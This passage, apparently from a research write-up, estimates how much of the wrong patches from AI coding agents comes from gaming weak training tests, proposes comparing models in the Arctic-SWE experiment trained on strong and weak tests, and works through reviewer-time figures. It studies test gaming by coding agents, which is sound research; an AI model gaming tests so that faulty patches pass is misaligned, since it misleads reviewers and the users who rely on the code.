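Gaming would account for most of the wrong patches only if training on strong tests instead of weak ones cut their number by more than half, for example from 20 in a hundred to below 10. I found no such pair of figures for coding agents. The *Arctic-SWE* experiment already has models trained both ways, so judging their passing patches with the same independent tests would provide the comparison.

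The claim could also be true even if gaming takes up little of the reviewers' time. Faults that come from training but involve no exploit belong in E. Suppose weak training tests had caused 13 of the 25 ordinary faults in the original example. Repairing those 13 would take 338 minutes, which together with the 380 minutes due to gaming is about 35% of the total. Better training tests could then prevent more than half of the faults but save only about a third of the time, because reviewers would still spend 1,000 minutes checking for ordinary faults until they had reason to trust the patches more.
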